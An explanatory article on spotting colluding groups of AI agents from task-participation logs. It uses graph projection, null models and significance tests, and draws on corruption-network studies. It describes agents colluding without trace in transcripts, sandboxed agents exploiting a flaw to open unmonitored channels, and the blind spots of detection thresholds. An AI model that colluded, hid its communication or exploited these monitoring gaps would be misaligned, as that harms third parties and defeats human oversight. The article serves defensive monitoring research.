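# Detecting collusive groups of AI agents from records of who worked with whom

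## Collusion, co-involvement graphs and the terms used

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, buying things and calling other programs. Companies now run many agents side by side and let them share work. Some of those agents may collude, which roughly means working together, in a way that harms someone else, toward an end that nobody responsible for them wanted. Collusion has already happened outside the laboratory, in incidents in 2026, and *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analysed one of them statistically.

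An overseer can use network science to look for such groups. The overseer takes the log of which agents took part in which tasks, draws a graph that joins two agents if they worked on the same task, and looks for pairs or clusters that work together suspiciously often. Researchers on political corruption have drawn the same kind of graph, joining people named in the same scandals.

### What an agent leaves behind in a log

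Definitions of "agent" vary a lot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by listing four properties that each of the 30 widely used products it surveyed had to have. The product must work with little human oversight. It must pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, tested in practice as making at least three tool calls without help. It must be able to change things outside itself, which in practice means write access to a computer, so a chatbot that only talks does not qualify. It must also cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

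OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data for software, has a draft format for recording what AI agents do. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the record of a call to an agent can include the agent's ID, name and version, a conversation ID, the name of the underlying model and the number of input and output tokens (chunks of text). Recording the text of the messages is opt-in, with a warning that it probably contains sensitive information. A log that uses the defaults therefore shows which agents took part but not what they said. Even the record of who took part may be unreliable, because an agent ID is required only where one applies.

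When one company's agent hands work to another company's, the overseer sees less of the other side. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for such handovers, gives each task an ID, a context ID, a state such as "working" or "completed", a history and any output. The protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

Going by public documentation, Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces with visible reasoning in 10 of 30 agent products and summarised reasoning in 6. Another 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit.

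An overseer with access to every message should probably read many of them. But agents work at a speed and scale that defeat traditional monitoring, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, and the text is often missing or off limits for privacy reasons. Even when the text is available, it may not reveal collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) tests its detectors in settings where agents started colluding without being told to. In one of those settings, agents mentioned the coordination anywhere in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

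A participation record is comparatively easy to keep, and an agent can't hide that it was on a task by choosing its words carefully. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed keeping such records through agent identifiers and activity logs, partly to track interactions among several agents. But a participation record doesn't show the overseer what the agents did once they were on the task together, and that omission matters a great deal for collusion.

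### What counts as collusion

No universal definition exists. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, settle for "unwanted cooperation between AI systems", which is fine as a gloss but hard to test against data. Rose and colleagues give a formal version. On their working definition, a group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if it meets two conditions:

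- **Communication.** Every member has by then exchanged information with every other member. Passing word through an intermediary counts, and so does observing what another agent did earlier.
- **Harmful action.** Every member takes an action that serves the group's goal and leaves somebody outside the group worse off.

A stricter version also requires causality, meaning that the agents would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. Rose and colleagues would like to keep this condition but drop it in practice, because checking it means re-running the episode with the message removed, which an overseer with a real log usually can't do. The working version requires only that the communication and the harm occur together.

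Definitions of collusion differ on who decides what is harmful. In 2023, Foxabbott and colleagues used each agent's own utility (a number for how much it values an outcome) to determine whether the colluders gained and the victims lost. Rose and colleagues object that it isn't clear that language models have coherent utilities, and leave the judgement to outsiders such as the platform's operator.

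From here on, "collusion" means that agents in contact, in this broad sense, work together toward an end that their developers or principals (the people they act for) did not intend and that leaves others worse off. A "ring" is a group that colludes repeatedly across tasks. Repetition is an added requirement, since a single episode can satisfy the formal definition.

Agents that communicate without causing harm are engaged in ordinary cooperation, as when a coding agent and a testing agent trade messages all day and ship working software. Two agents can also make the same bad choice without any contact, because they run on the same model and learned the same habits. This is parallel behaviour rather than collusion. Hammond and colleagues note that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication. This matters in practice for AI agents because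 nearly all the products in the 2025 index rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

Tacit collusion falls between these cases. In economics, the term describes firms that keep prices high by watching and matching one another's prices without talking to each other. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017 onward, after which margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. On the definition above, those algorithms communicated if each observed the other's past prices and responded to them, but not if they reached the same high price because both read the same wholesale data. A table of prices alone might not show which of these happened.

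Agents on a shared task normally see some of each other's output, so one shared task is often enough to meet the communication condition. That leaves the harm condition to separate collusion from teamwork, and a participation log, which lists who took part in what, holds no information about harm. A detector working from such a log can produce at most a "flag", meaning an output that marks a pair or group as deserving investigation.

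### Six agents and five tasks

A small invented log is enough to define the graph terms. In it, six agents, A to F, have worked on five tasks, T1 to T5. A 1 means the agent took part in the task.

| Agent | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | Tasks in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
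| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A **two-mode graph**, also called a bipartite graph, has two kinds of node, and ties only join nodes of different kinds. Here the nodes are agents and tasks, and each 1 in the table is a tie between an agent and a task, so no tie joins two agents directly. This graph has 14 ties. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (Neal, Cadieux and colleagues, 2023) reviews the same structure in data on authors and articles, legislators and bills, and plants and pollinators. A node's **degree** is its number of ties, so an agent's degree is the number of tasks it has worked on.

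**Projection** drops the tasks and joins two agents directly if they had at least one task in common. The result here is the co-involvement graph. Of the 15 possible pairs of agents, 11 have a tie. The four that don't are A–F, B–F, C–D and D–E.

Each tie can also carry a weight, the number of tasks the two agents share. Multiplying the two agents' table entries for each task and adding up the products gives this number. For A and B, it is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3. The other ten ties have weight 1.

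Projection loses information. Without the weights, A–B looks exactly like D–F. The unweighted graph also doesn't determine the log behind it. A log of only four tasks, with members {A,B,C,E}, {A,B,D}, {C,E,F} and {D,F}, gives the same 11 ties, yet in it A and B share just two tasks, and so do C and E. *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs* makes the general point that many two-mode graphs can lead to one projection. Weights recover some of the lost information but not all of it. Three separate two-agent tasks, {A,B}, {A,C} and {B,C}, would add exactly the same weights as the single task T1.

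A **clique** is a set of nodes that all have ties to one another. A, B and C form one because they all worked on T1. Every task makes its members a clique, and a task with k agents creates k(k − 1)/2 ties, so a task with 50 agents creates 1,225.

A, B, C and E also form a clique, though no single task included all four. Their ties come from T1, T3 and T4 combined. *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) attributes such cliques to the fact that a projection keeps only pairwise information, even when it keeps every weight. An investigator could therefore mistake these four agents for a team that worked together on one task.

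A **null model** is a random version of the data that keeps stated features and shows what chance alone would produce. A and B share three tasks, but they are also the two busiest agents, and busy agents will share some tasks by chance. The simplest null model here keeps the number of tasks per agent and assigns the tasks at random. Since A and B each took part in 3 of the 5 tasks, they would then share 3 × 3 / 5 = 1.8 on average. Two shared tasks would need no explanation, but A and B share three, which is the most they could.

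Neal and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to generate many random logs, count the tasks that A and B share in each, and find the fraction in which they share at least as many as in the real log. That fraction is the p-value. The analyst has to choose which features of the real log the random logs keep, and could also hold the size of each task fixed, so that T5 always has two agents. Each choice defines a different null model, which gives a different distribution of shared tasks and so a different p-value for the same pair. Catalano and Mantegna (2026) compare several such choices in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*.

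A **community** is a set of nodes with more ties among themselves than a null model predicts. One candidate division of the six agents is {A,B,D} and {C,E,F}. The weights in the co-involvement graph add up to 13, of which 8 is inside the two groups. Modularity, the most common score for a division, is the share of tie weight inside the groups (here 8/13) minus the share expected by chance. *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks* (2019) examines whether projection can destroy communities in the two-mode graph or create spurious ones.

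**Link prediction** ranks the pairs that have no tie by how likely they are to have one in missing or future data. The example has four such pairs. A and F have never shared a task, but both have worked with C, D and E, which a method might treat as a hint that they will work together. The pair A–B is not ranked because it already has a tie. Predicting who will work together next is a different task from judging whether an existing partnership is suspicious.

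### What could explain A and B

The repeated tie between A and B could be a sign of collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) states that collusion is easier when a fairly small set of actors interacts repeatedly and can observe one another's behaviour. A and B fit that description well, since neither has ever worked without the other, while the third member of the team changed every time, from C to D to E. If A and B are a ring, then C, D and E are possible victims, and the obvious thing to check is what happened to them on those tasks.

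Innocent explanations are at least as easy to find. The scheduler (the person or program that assigns agents to tasks) may pair A with B deliberately, because one writes code and the other checks it. The pairing can also happen without anyone intending it. In A2A, each agent publishes a card listing its skills, and a routing agent uses those skills to decide where to send work, so two agents whose cards suit the same kind of job will keep working together. A and B may also each handle so many tasks that they often overlap, or T1, T2 and T4 may be one long job that the logging software split into three records.

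Telling collusion from legitimate cooperation is hard even for a monitor with access to far more than a participation log. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), which examines how researchers evaluate such monitors, includes test groups that appear to be colluding but aren't. In some, the agents coordinate honestly over a private channel. In others, agents are told to collude but refuse. In a participation log, agents who refused would look the same as agents who colluded, because both worked on the task.

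The graph can also miss contact between agents, since they can communicate without sharing a task in the log. Rose and colleagues describe one of the 2026 incidents, in which agents confined to sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) exploited a software flaw to build unmonitored channels to one another. A and F have no tie, but if they had built such a channel, the table above would be the same.

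## What the corruption networks recorded

The corruption studies start with the same kind of table as above, with people in place of agents and scandals in place of tasks. Most of this work uses two data sets, one from Brazil and one from Spain, and mostly the same researchers have analysed both.

### Two lists compiled from the press

Ribeiro, Alves and colleagues (2018), in *The dynamical structure of political corruption networks*, built the Brazilian list by hand. They began with a Wikipedia article on the country's political scandals and kept the 65 for which they could find a reliable account of who took part. They consulted more than 300 news articles and took most of their information from one weekly magazine and two daily newspapers. They left out very recent cases whose legal status was still open. The list has 404 people and runs from 1987 to 2014.

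*Universality of political corruption networks* (Martins, da Cunha and colleagues, 2022) takes its Spanish data from Casos Aislados, a non-profit website that tries to list every known corruption scandal in the country and also relies on the press. The data, extracted in May 2020, cover 437 scandals from 1989 to 2018 and 2,753 people. Later papers count 2,695 people because they drop isolated scandals involving only one person, as Pessa, Martins and colleagues explain in *Structural roles and gender disparities in corruption networks* (2025). The 58 missing people had no ties to anyone, so dropping them hardly affects the graph.

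Both teams warn that a person listed in a scandal may never have been convicted, or may have done nothing illegal, and that some participants probably escaped notice.

### Small scandals joined by a few repeat offenders

Most scandals were small. Only 17% of the Brazilian scandals and 20% of the Spanish ones involved more than ten people. Sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the share of scandals with at least a given number of people falls by a constant fraction for each person added to that number. The distribution's one parameter is a characteristic size, which Ribeiro and colleagues estimated at 7.5 people for Brazil (rounded to eight) and Martins and colleagues at around seven for both Brazil and Spain. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that large schemes are hard to manage and hide. But in an agent log, the scheduler mostly determines the size of a task.

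The exponential curve does not fit the biggest scandals, which involved 47 people in Brazil and 64 in Spain, according to Prates, Pessa and colleagues (2026) in *Bipartite structure and dynamics of political corruption networks*. With a characteristic size of seven, only about one scandal in 9,000 should involve at least 64 people, and the Spanish list has only 437 scandals. These few large scandals add disproportionately many ties to the co-involvement graph, because every scandal becomes a clique, in which each person is tied to all the others. The 47-person scandal alone accounts for 1,081 of the 3,549 ties in the Brazilian graph.

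Someone who appears in a single scandal has ties only inside it, so only repeat offenders can join one scandal's clique to another's. Martins and colleagues found that repeat offenders made up about 14% of the people in the Brazilian network and 9% in the Spanish one. They connect the cliques in each network's largest connected component, the largest set of people who can all reach one another along ties. By the last year in the data, this component contained 77% of the people in the Brazilian network and 40% in the Spanish one.

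The component grew in jumps. In Brazil it went from 23% to 50% of the people between 1997 and 1998, when a new scandal linked two existing groups, and from 36% to 73% between 2004 and 2005, when the Mensalão vote-buying scandal linked four. Spain had a similar jump between 2011 and 2012. In each case, a handful of people already in the graph appeared in a new scandal and connected groups that had been separate.

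Martins and colleagues then built a simple model of this growth:

1. Start with an empty graph and add scandals one at a time, each as a clique whose size comes from an exponential distribution with a characteristic size of seven.
2. Let the number of repeat offenders rise in proportion to the number of people, at a rate α, once the graph has passed a small minimum size.
3. When a new repeat offender is due, pick someone already in the graph at random and put that person in the next scandal. With a small probability (0.025), pick someone who is a repeat offender already.

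Martins and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each of 50 values of α, adding 1,000 scandals per run. With a low α the graph stays in fragments, and with a high α nearly everyone ends up in one component. The change is steepest at α = 0.065, which they call the critical rate. The measured rates are 0.09 for Spain and 0.14 for Brazil, and they conclude that corruption networks operate close to the critical point. This conclusion is weak for Brazil, whose rate is more than double the critical one.

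Arithmetic mostly explains where the threshold falls. If each scandal is a point and each repeat offender is a link between two points, then at seven people per scandal, a rate of 0.065 gives roughly one link for every two points, the density at which a purely random graph begins to form one large cluster. An agent log would normally be far above that density. The six agents in the invented log average 2.3 tasks each and already form a single component, so belonging to the same component as a known colluder would be very weak evidence of collusion.

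The model picks repeat offenders at random, with no loyalty between partners, yet it reproduces much of what the two countries' networks have in common. Those shared regularities are therefore not evidence that the same groups kept working together. For example, clustering (how often two partners of the same person are also tied to each other) is 0.95 in the model and 0.91 in the Spanish data, so joining cliques at random is enough to produce very high clustering. The model does worse on distances. People in Spain's largest component are 5.1 steps apart on average, against 9.2 in the simulations, so the real network has some structure that joining cliques at random doesn't reproduce.

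### The two-mode reanalysis of January 2026

Prates and colleagues went back to the two-mode graph of people and cases, on the grounds that projection mixes up properties of the people with properties of the scandals. The average person took part in 1.21 cases in Brazil and 1.16 in Spain. The most active person had six cases in Brazil and 24 in Spain. (Their average of 7.1 people per Brazilian case doesn't quite square with this, since 404 × 1.21 / 65 comes to 7.5.)

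With averages this close to one, few pairs of people can have worked together repeatedly. Combined with the rates of repeat offending above, these averages imply that repeat offenders had about two and a half cases each in Brazil and just under three in Spain. Martins and colleagues estimated that about 2.5% of people had more than two scandals, which in Brazil is around ten people. Two Brazilians could have shared three scandals, as A and B shared three tasks, only if both were among those ten.

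Prates and colleagues also report that density, the share of all possible person–case ties that exist, falls as the networks grow, to 0.019 in Brazil and 0.003 in Spain. They take this as a sign that growth comes from new people rather than repeated collaboration. They are right, but density adds little to the averages. It equals the average number of cases per person divided by the number of cases, so it has to fall if people keep averaging about 1.2 cases while the number of cases grows.

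Their more informative measure is redundancy, which comes in two versions:

- **For a person** with at least two cases, take every pair of those cases. Redundancy is the fraction of pairs in which some other person also took part in both.
- **For a case**, take every pair of its participants. Redundancy is the fraction of pairs who also appear together in at least one other case.

In the invented log, A worked on T1, T2 and T4, each time with B, so A's redundancy is 1. T1's participants formed three pairs, and only one pair, A and B, worked together again, so T1's redundancy is 1/3.

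In both countries, average redundancy is clearly higher for people than for cases. Prates and colleagues infer that a small group of repeat offenders worked mostly with newcomers and avoided lasting partnerships. They suggest the motive was secrecy, since reusing a partner makes it easier to trace one scheme from the records of another.

This claims more than the comparison supports. High redundancy for a person means that at least one old partner came back. The invented log shows the same ordering, with an average of 0.33 for agents and 0.20 for tasks, even though it contains a pair that never separates. Low case redundancy supports the newcomer reading better, because it means most pairs met only once. But most people appeared in only one scandal, so they couldn't have met anyone twice. Testing whether repeat offenders *avoided* old partners would require a null model that keeps each person's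 number of cases, and Prates and colleagues don't compare redundancy with such a model.

So most of a repeat offender's partners were probably new, though it isn't clear why. Whatever the reason, the corruption record mainly shows individuals who appear repeatedly, and has few examples of anything like a ring.

The reanalysis also looked for unusual individuals. In the co-involvement graph, a person in one scandal involving 47 people has 46 ties, while a person in six scandals of five people each has at most 24, so ranking by number of ties places the one-time participant higher. Prates and colleagues therefore described each person by number of cases, number of distinct partners and average case size. They then used an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random points. The fewer splits it takes to separate a person from everyone else, the more anomalous the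 algorithm rates that person.

The algorithm flagged 14 people in Spain and three in Brazil. Those totals reflect the expected share of anomalous people, which Prates and colleagues set at 0.5%, a figure they call ad hoc. The flagged people were mostly involved in small and mid-sized scandals, and none appeared in Spain's two largest cases. Some looked ordinary or even peripheral in the co-involvement graph. The anomaly score correlated moderately with a person's number of ties and much more weakly with two other common measures of centrality. Most of the flagged people rose in the anomaly ranking over several years, and one became an outlier 27 years after first appearing.

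An overseer of AI agents could compute the same three numbers from a task log, and Prates and colleagues say the approach transfers to any two-mode data. They also say they had no ground truth to check the flags against. In their data, a high score indicates an unusual career among people already linked to corruption, but in a task log it might indicate a popular coding agent.

### A graph of the accused and a graph of everyone

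The Brazilian and Spanish graphs include only people named in scandal reports, and each tie links two people named in the same scandal. Journalists and investigators had judged, rightly or wrongly, that something harmful took place before anyone drew the graph. The comparison with AI agents first fails here, because most nodes in an agent graph will normally be innocent and most ties will come from ordinary work.

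A useful detector has to separate colluding groups from the much larger number of groups that merely work together. The corruption graphs contain no ordinary groups, so nobody can use them to estimate how often a method would flag honest colleagues. They also omit the committees, contracts and campaigns that the people in them shared without scandal. Pessa and colleagues acknowledge that the complete networks of interaction between politics and other sectors "remain inaccessible". Ribeiro and colleagues used the Brazilian graph to predict future partnerships among people already in it, and the same gap limits those predictions.

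*Analyzing the Bills-Voting Dynamics and Predicting Corruption-Convictions Among Brazilian Congressmen* (Colliri and Zhao, 2019) came closer to a graph of everyone. Its network included all 2,455 members of Brazil's lower house who voted on a bill between 1991 and 2019, and linked each one to the colleague with the most similar voting record. Only 33 of them, or 1.3%, had been convicted of or arrested for corruption or other financial crimes.

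The convicted members' positions in this network looked much like everyone else's, so position alone would have been almost no help in finding them. For example, 62.0% of the convicted members had all their ties inside their own community, compared with 63.1% of the others.

Starting from known offenders worked better. Colliri and Zhao labelled each convicted member's closest voting ally as a future convict, and about 24% of these labels were correct. That is far above 1.3%, so voting records do contain some information about corruption, but about three in four of the labels went to people with no conviction.

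They also report an accuracy of 90% for the top ten predictions in a much smaller graph of 211 people, made up of the 33 convicted members and their neighbours. Convicts make up 16% of that graph, so random picks would be right about 16% of the time. Convicts also keep all their neighbours in the graph, while the other members lose any who fall outside it, and this difference could itself help an algorithm tell the two groups apart. An overseer who has not yet caught any colluding agents couldn't build such a graph.

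### Which cases reached the lists

The data could include only scandals that had been exposed and reported, and the lists missed many of those. Abreu (2022), in *La corrupción política en España*, searched two digital press archives by hand and found 3,743 Spanish cases that became public between 2000 and 2020. Casos Aislados had 587 by 2021. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Abreu counts separate court proceedings from one affair as separate cases. Even so, Abreu concludes that earlier sources had underestimated how much corruption there was, and notes that the press gives little information about small municipalities.

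The gaps are unlikely to be random. *The Spanish Setting*, numeroteca's thesis chapter on Spain's media and corruption scandals, reports that the country's two leading newspapers, El País and El Mundo, covered stories very differently depending on the party involved. *In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025) describes a more general "spotlight" effect in data on covert networks. Investigators with limited resources concentrate on the people they already suspect and see less of everyone else. A person who hides one tie is also likely to hide others, so missing ties come in clusters.

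Press attention could distort the quantities these studies measure. If reporters dig into the other dealings of a politician they have already exposed, they will find more scandals that share that politician. The repeat offending and mergers between components in the data would then partly reflect how reporters work. A ring that protected its members well from exposure would not appear at all.

Martins and colleagues responded to this concern by deleting up to 40% of the scandals at random, and found that the characteristic sizes and growth patterns held. The results therefore don't depend on a few cases, but random deletion doesn't reproduce uneven detection, which misses some kinds of people and ties far more than others. Prates and colleagues argue that the same regularities appear in two countries with different institutions, in lists compiled by different people. They expect the data's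 limitations to weaken the patterns rather than create them.

Agreement between two countries is evidence against a quirk of one newspaper or one compiler. It is weaker evidence against a bias that both lists share, because both come from the press. Data from a third country, Colombia, give mixed support. Rodríguez-García, Mesa-Pineda and Nicolás-Carlock (2026), in *Unequal Access to Power in Corruption Networks*, drew the same kind of graph from a database that Transparencia por Colombia, an anti-corruption organisation, compiled from regional press reports and other public sources.

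| | Brazil | Spain | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1987–2014 | 1989–2018 | 1995–2022 |
| Scandals or cases | 65 | 437 | 1,080 |
| People | 404 | 2,695 | 4,168 |
| Cases per person | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Repeat offenders | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| People in the largest component | 77% | 40% | 16% |

Repeat offending is low in all three countries. The claim about the critical rate is less well supported, since Colombia's rate of 5% is below the model's threshold and its graph is in 859 separate pieces. Rodríguez-García and colleagues claim only that their results show patterns of *documented* co-participation, and that limit is fair for the other two countries as well.

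An overseer with a complete task log avoids this selection problem, because the log includes every agent that worked, whether or not it was caught. A graph built from published reports of AI incidents would have the full selection problem.

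## Building ties between agents from task records

Most ties in a co-involvement graph come from ordinary work, so the overseer needs to measure how strong each tie is and estimate how strong it would be if nobody were colluding.

### From log entries to weighted ties

The overseer first fills in the table of agents and tasks by deciding which log entries belong to the same agent, where one task ends and the next begins, and whether an agent that answered one brief query took part. Mistakes in these decisions lead to wrong ties later. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built coauthorship graphs from papers published between 1995 and 1999. In the biomedical database, one T. Suzuki appeared to have written 1,697 papers, about one a day, and Newman thought it more likely that several scientists had the same name. Similarly, if many copies of an agent use one ID, they would appear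 in the table as a single, very active agent.

For each task, the overseer then adds 1 to the weight of every pair of agents who worked on it. Because a task with n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the total weight it adds to the graph grows roughly with the square of its size. One 50-agent task adds about as much weight as 408 three-agent tasks, although the large task involves only 50 individual participations and the small ones involve 1,224.

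Papers in Newman's high-energy physics database had nine authors on average, but some had hundreds, and the average physicist had 173 coauthors over five years. Newman doubted that anyone could know 173 colleagues well.

To correct this, Newman assumes that each of a paper's n authors divides their time equally among the other n − 1. Each shared paper then adds 1/(n − 1) to the weight of the tie between two authors. In the six-agent log, A and B shared three tasks, each with three agents, so their tie has a weight of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. D and F shared one task with no other agents, so their tie has a weight of 1, while the tie between A and C has a weight of 0.5. An agent's weights now add up to the number of tasks it did with others, which for A is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. The 50-agent task adds 25 to the total weight of all ties instead of 1,225.

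This weighting stops large tasks from dominating the graph, but it is a risky way to look for collusion. It assumes that people in small teams know each other better, whereas colluding agents might prefer large tasks. Two agents who collude on three tasks with 50 agents each would have a weight of 3/49, or 0.06, far below the weight of 1 for an innocent pair that met once on a two-agent task. The weighting also doesn't correct for how busy agents are. A weight of 1.5 might be remarkable for two agents with three tasks each but trivial for two agents with three hundred each.

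### Testing a pair against chance

Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, proposed keeping a tie only if the two nodes share more than chance would explain. Suppose a log has N tasks, of which one agent worked on a and another on b. If the second agent's tasks are a random draw from the N, the chance that the two share exactly x tasks is

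C(a, x) × C(N − a, b − x) / C(N, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. Adding up the chances for x and every larger number gives the p-value.

A and B each worked on three of the five tasks, and never worked apart. Only one of the ten possible draws gives this complete overlap, so the p-value is 0.1, and five tasks are too few to rule out chance.

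In a log with 1,000 agents and 10,000 tasks, where each agent worked on 100 tasks, an innocent pair shares 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 task on average. The chance that a pair shares five or more is 0.0032, but 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, so about 1,600 pairs will reach five by luck. If each agent instead joins each task independently with a probability of 1%, so that 100 tasks is only the average, the chance rises to 0.0037 and the number of pairs to about 1,800.

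| Tasks shared, at least | Innocent pairs expected (exactly 100 tasks each) | Innocent pairs expected (100 tasks on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 240 | 300 |
| 7 | 30 | 42 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A threshold of ten flags almost no innocent pairs. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common way to allow for many tests, gives the same threshold when agents have exactly 100 tasks. It divides the usual 5% level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 499,500, or about one in ten million.

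Saracco, Straka and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks*, object that Bonferroni often leaves a nearly empty graph. They prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no bigger than its rank times 0.05 / 499,500, and flags every pair up to that point. This makes a moderately unusual pair easier to flag when many other pairs are also unusual. A single pair with eight shared tasks would not be flagged. But if all 66 pairs in a ring of twelve agents shared eight tasks each, this rule would flag all 66, along with about three innocent pairs, while Bonferroni would flag none of them.

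Saracco and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction where even one false positive would be a problem. The looser rule is probably acceptable if a flag only leads someone to read a few transcripts, but it shouldn't be used if a flag automatically suspends two agents.

### Keeping the sizes of tasks

The hypergeometric test holds each agent's number of tasks fixed but ignores task size, which matters because tasks with many agents bring many pairs together. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 tasks have 208 agents each and the other 9,900 have eight. Every agent can still have exactly 100 tasks, but innocent pairs now share an average of 4.9 tasks. The test's expected average would still be 1, and with a threshold of five shared tasks it would flag roughly half of all pairs.

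Catalano and Mantegna derive an approximate correction for sparse data. The average overlap is about (ab/N)(1 + ρ), where ρ is the variance of the task sizes divided by the square of their mean. In this example ρ is 3.96, so the formula gives 4.96, close to the true figure.

A better null model keeps both the number of tasks per agent and the number of agents per task. An analyst can build one by shuffling the real log. If agent X worked on one task and agent Y on another, and neither worked on both, the analyst swaps them. Each swap leaves both counts unchanged, and after enough swaps the log is random.

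The six-agent log is small enough to count every possible log with the same totals instead of shuffling. There are 12,228, and A and B share all three of their tasks in 600 of them, so the p-value is 0.049, compared with 0.1 when the null model ignores task sizes. The choice of null model therefore determines whether the pair is significant at the conventional 5% level, although with 15 pairs to test, neither value would be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

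For large logs, p-values have to be estimated by sampling random logs, which is slow. Estimating a p-value of one in ten million takes at least ten million random logs, or nearly four months on a single processor at one second per log. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021), in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone*, report that a single sample of a large graph can take several seconds.

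The usual shortcut is to keep the totals only on average. As Neal and colleagues point out, physicists call the result the bipartite configuration model, while social scientists call much the same thing the stochastic degree sequence model. It works in three steps:

1. Give every combination of agent and task a probability, chosen so that the expected totals match the real ones.
2. For each task, multiply the two agents' probabilities to get the chance that both are on it.
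3. Treat the number of shared tasks as the sum of these independent events, each with its own chance, and calculate its distribution directly.

Neal, Domagalski and Sagan computed a million such probabilities in about 0.026 seconds.

The shortcut misses some pairs because it lets an agent's number of tasks vary from one random log to the next. The number of shared tasks then varies more too, so a given overlap looks less unusual. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan illustrate this with 100 firms and the cities where they have offices. Milan and Paris had 26 firms in common, which gave a p-value of 0.0033 with exact totals and 0.0275 with average totals. The cut-off was 0.025, so the two cities were tied only with exact totals. In the 1,000-agent log, ten shared tasks likewise pass the Bonferroni threshold if the null model gives every agent exactly 100 tasks, but narrowly fail if it gives them 100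 on average.

Catalano and Mantegna compared the methods on three real data sets, using the exact model as the benchmark. The table shows how many pairs each method flagged.

| Pairs tested | Variation in size (ρ) | Exact totals | Hypergeometric | Average totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms that share gene families | 0.87 | 882 | 2,067 | 604 |
| Countries that share exports | 0.26 | 672 | 1,532 | 291 |
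| Ingredients that share recipes | 0.02 | 373 | 293 | 228 |

The model with average totals flagged only pairs that the exact model also flagged. The hypergeometric test flagged more than twice as many pairs as the exact model where sizes varied a lot, but it produced no extra flags for the recipes, which all have similar numbers of ingredients. An overseer can therefore use the hypergeometric test if all tasks are about the same size, but not if they include both two-agent and 200-agent tasks. Catalano and Mantegna stress that the exact model is also only a hypothesis about what random behaviour looks like.

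### When the scheduler puts the same agents together

All these models assume that any agent can be assigned to any task, which isn't true of real schedulers. Suppose the scheduler in the 1,000-agent log divides the work into 20 specialties, each with 500 tasks and 50 agents. Each agent still has 100 tasks, and each task still has ten agents on average. But two agents in the same specialty now share 100 × 100 / 500 = 20 tasks on average, even without collusion.

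There are 24,500 such pairs, and all but about 20 of them reach the ten-task threshold that seemed safe before. Holding task sizes fixed doesn't help, because the sizes haven't changed. The overseer wouldn't notice anything odd in the overall average either, because the other 475,000 pairs share no tasks and the average pair still shares about one.

Rerunning the test on randomly rewired data, a common check, would also miss the problem. Tumminello and colleagues did this for each of their data sets, using the Bonferroni correction, and found no ties, as expected. The specialised log would pass this check too, because rewiring removes the specialties.

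An overseer can remove the false flags by building specialty into the null model, testing each pair only against the 500 tasks in its own specialty. Tumminello and colleagues did something similar with genomes, comparing organisms only on gene families of equal prevalence. Restricting the test this way also makes it much less sensitive. With 24,500 pairs to test, a pair must share 38 tasks to pass the Bonferroni threshold, which is 18 above average. In the unspecialised log, nine above average was enough. Two colluders who arrange ten extra tasks together would therefore be flagged in the unspecialised log but missed in the specialised one.

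*A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) explains that the same test can also look for pairs that share unusually few tasks. This might catch ring members who avoid each other to escape notice. It cannot work in the unspecialised log, where more than a third of innocent pairs share no tasks. Within a specialty, a pair with four or fewer shared tasks would be suspicious. But testing for both unusually few and unusually many shared tasks doubles the number of tests and raises the upper threshold from 38 to 39.

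*Stochastic Degree Sequence Model with Edge Constraints (SDSM-EC) for Backbone Extraction* (Neal and Neal, 2023) describes a more general fix. The analyst lists the combinations of agent and task that cannot occur, sets their probability to zero, and estimates the remaining probabilities from the permitted combinations alone. In the paper's toy example, Harvard students join only Harvard clubs and Yale students join only Yale clubs. The ordinary model produces close-knit groups at each university, but every tie disappears when the null model gives students zero probability of joining the other university's clubs.

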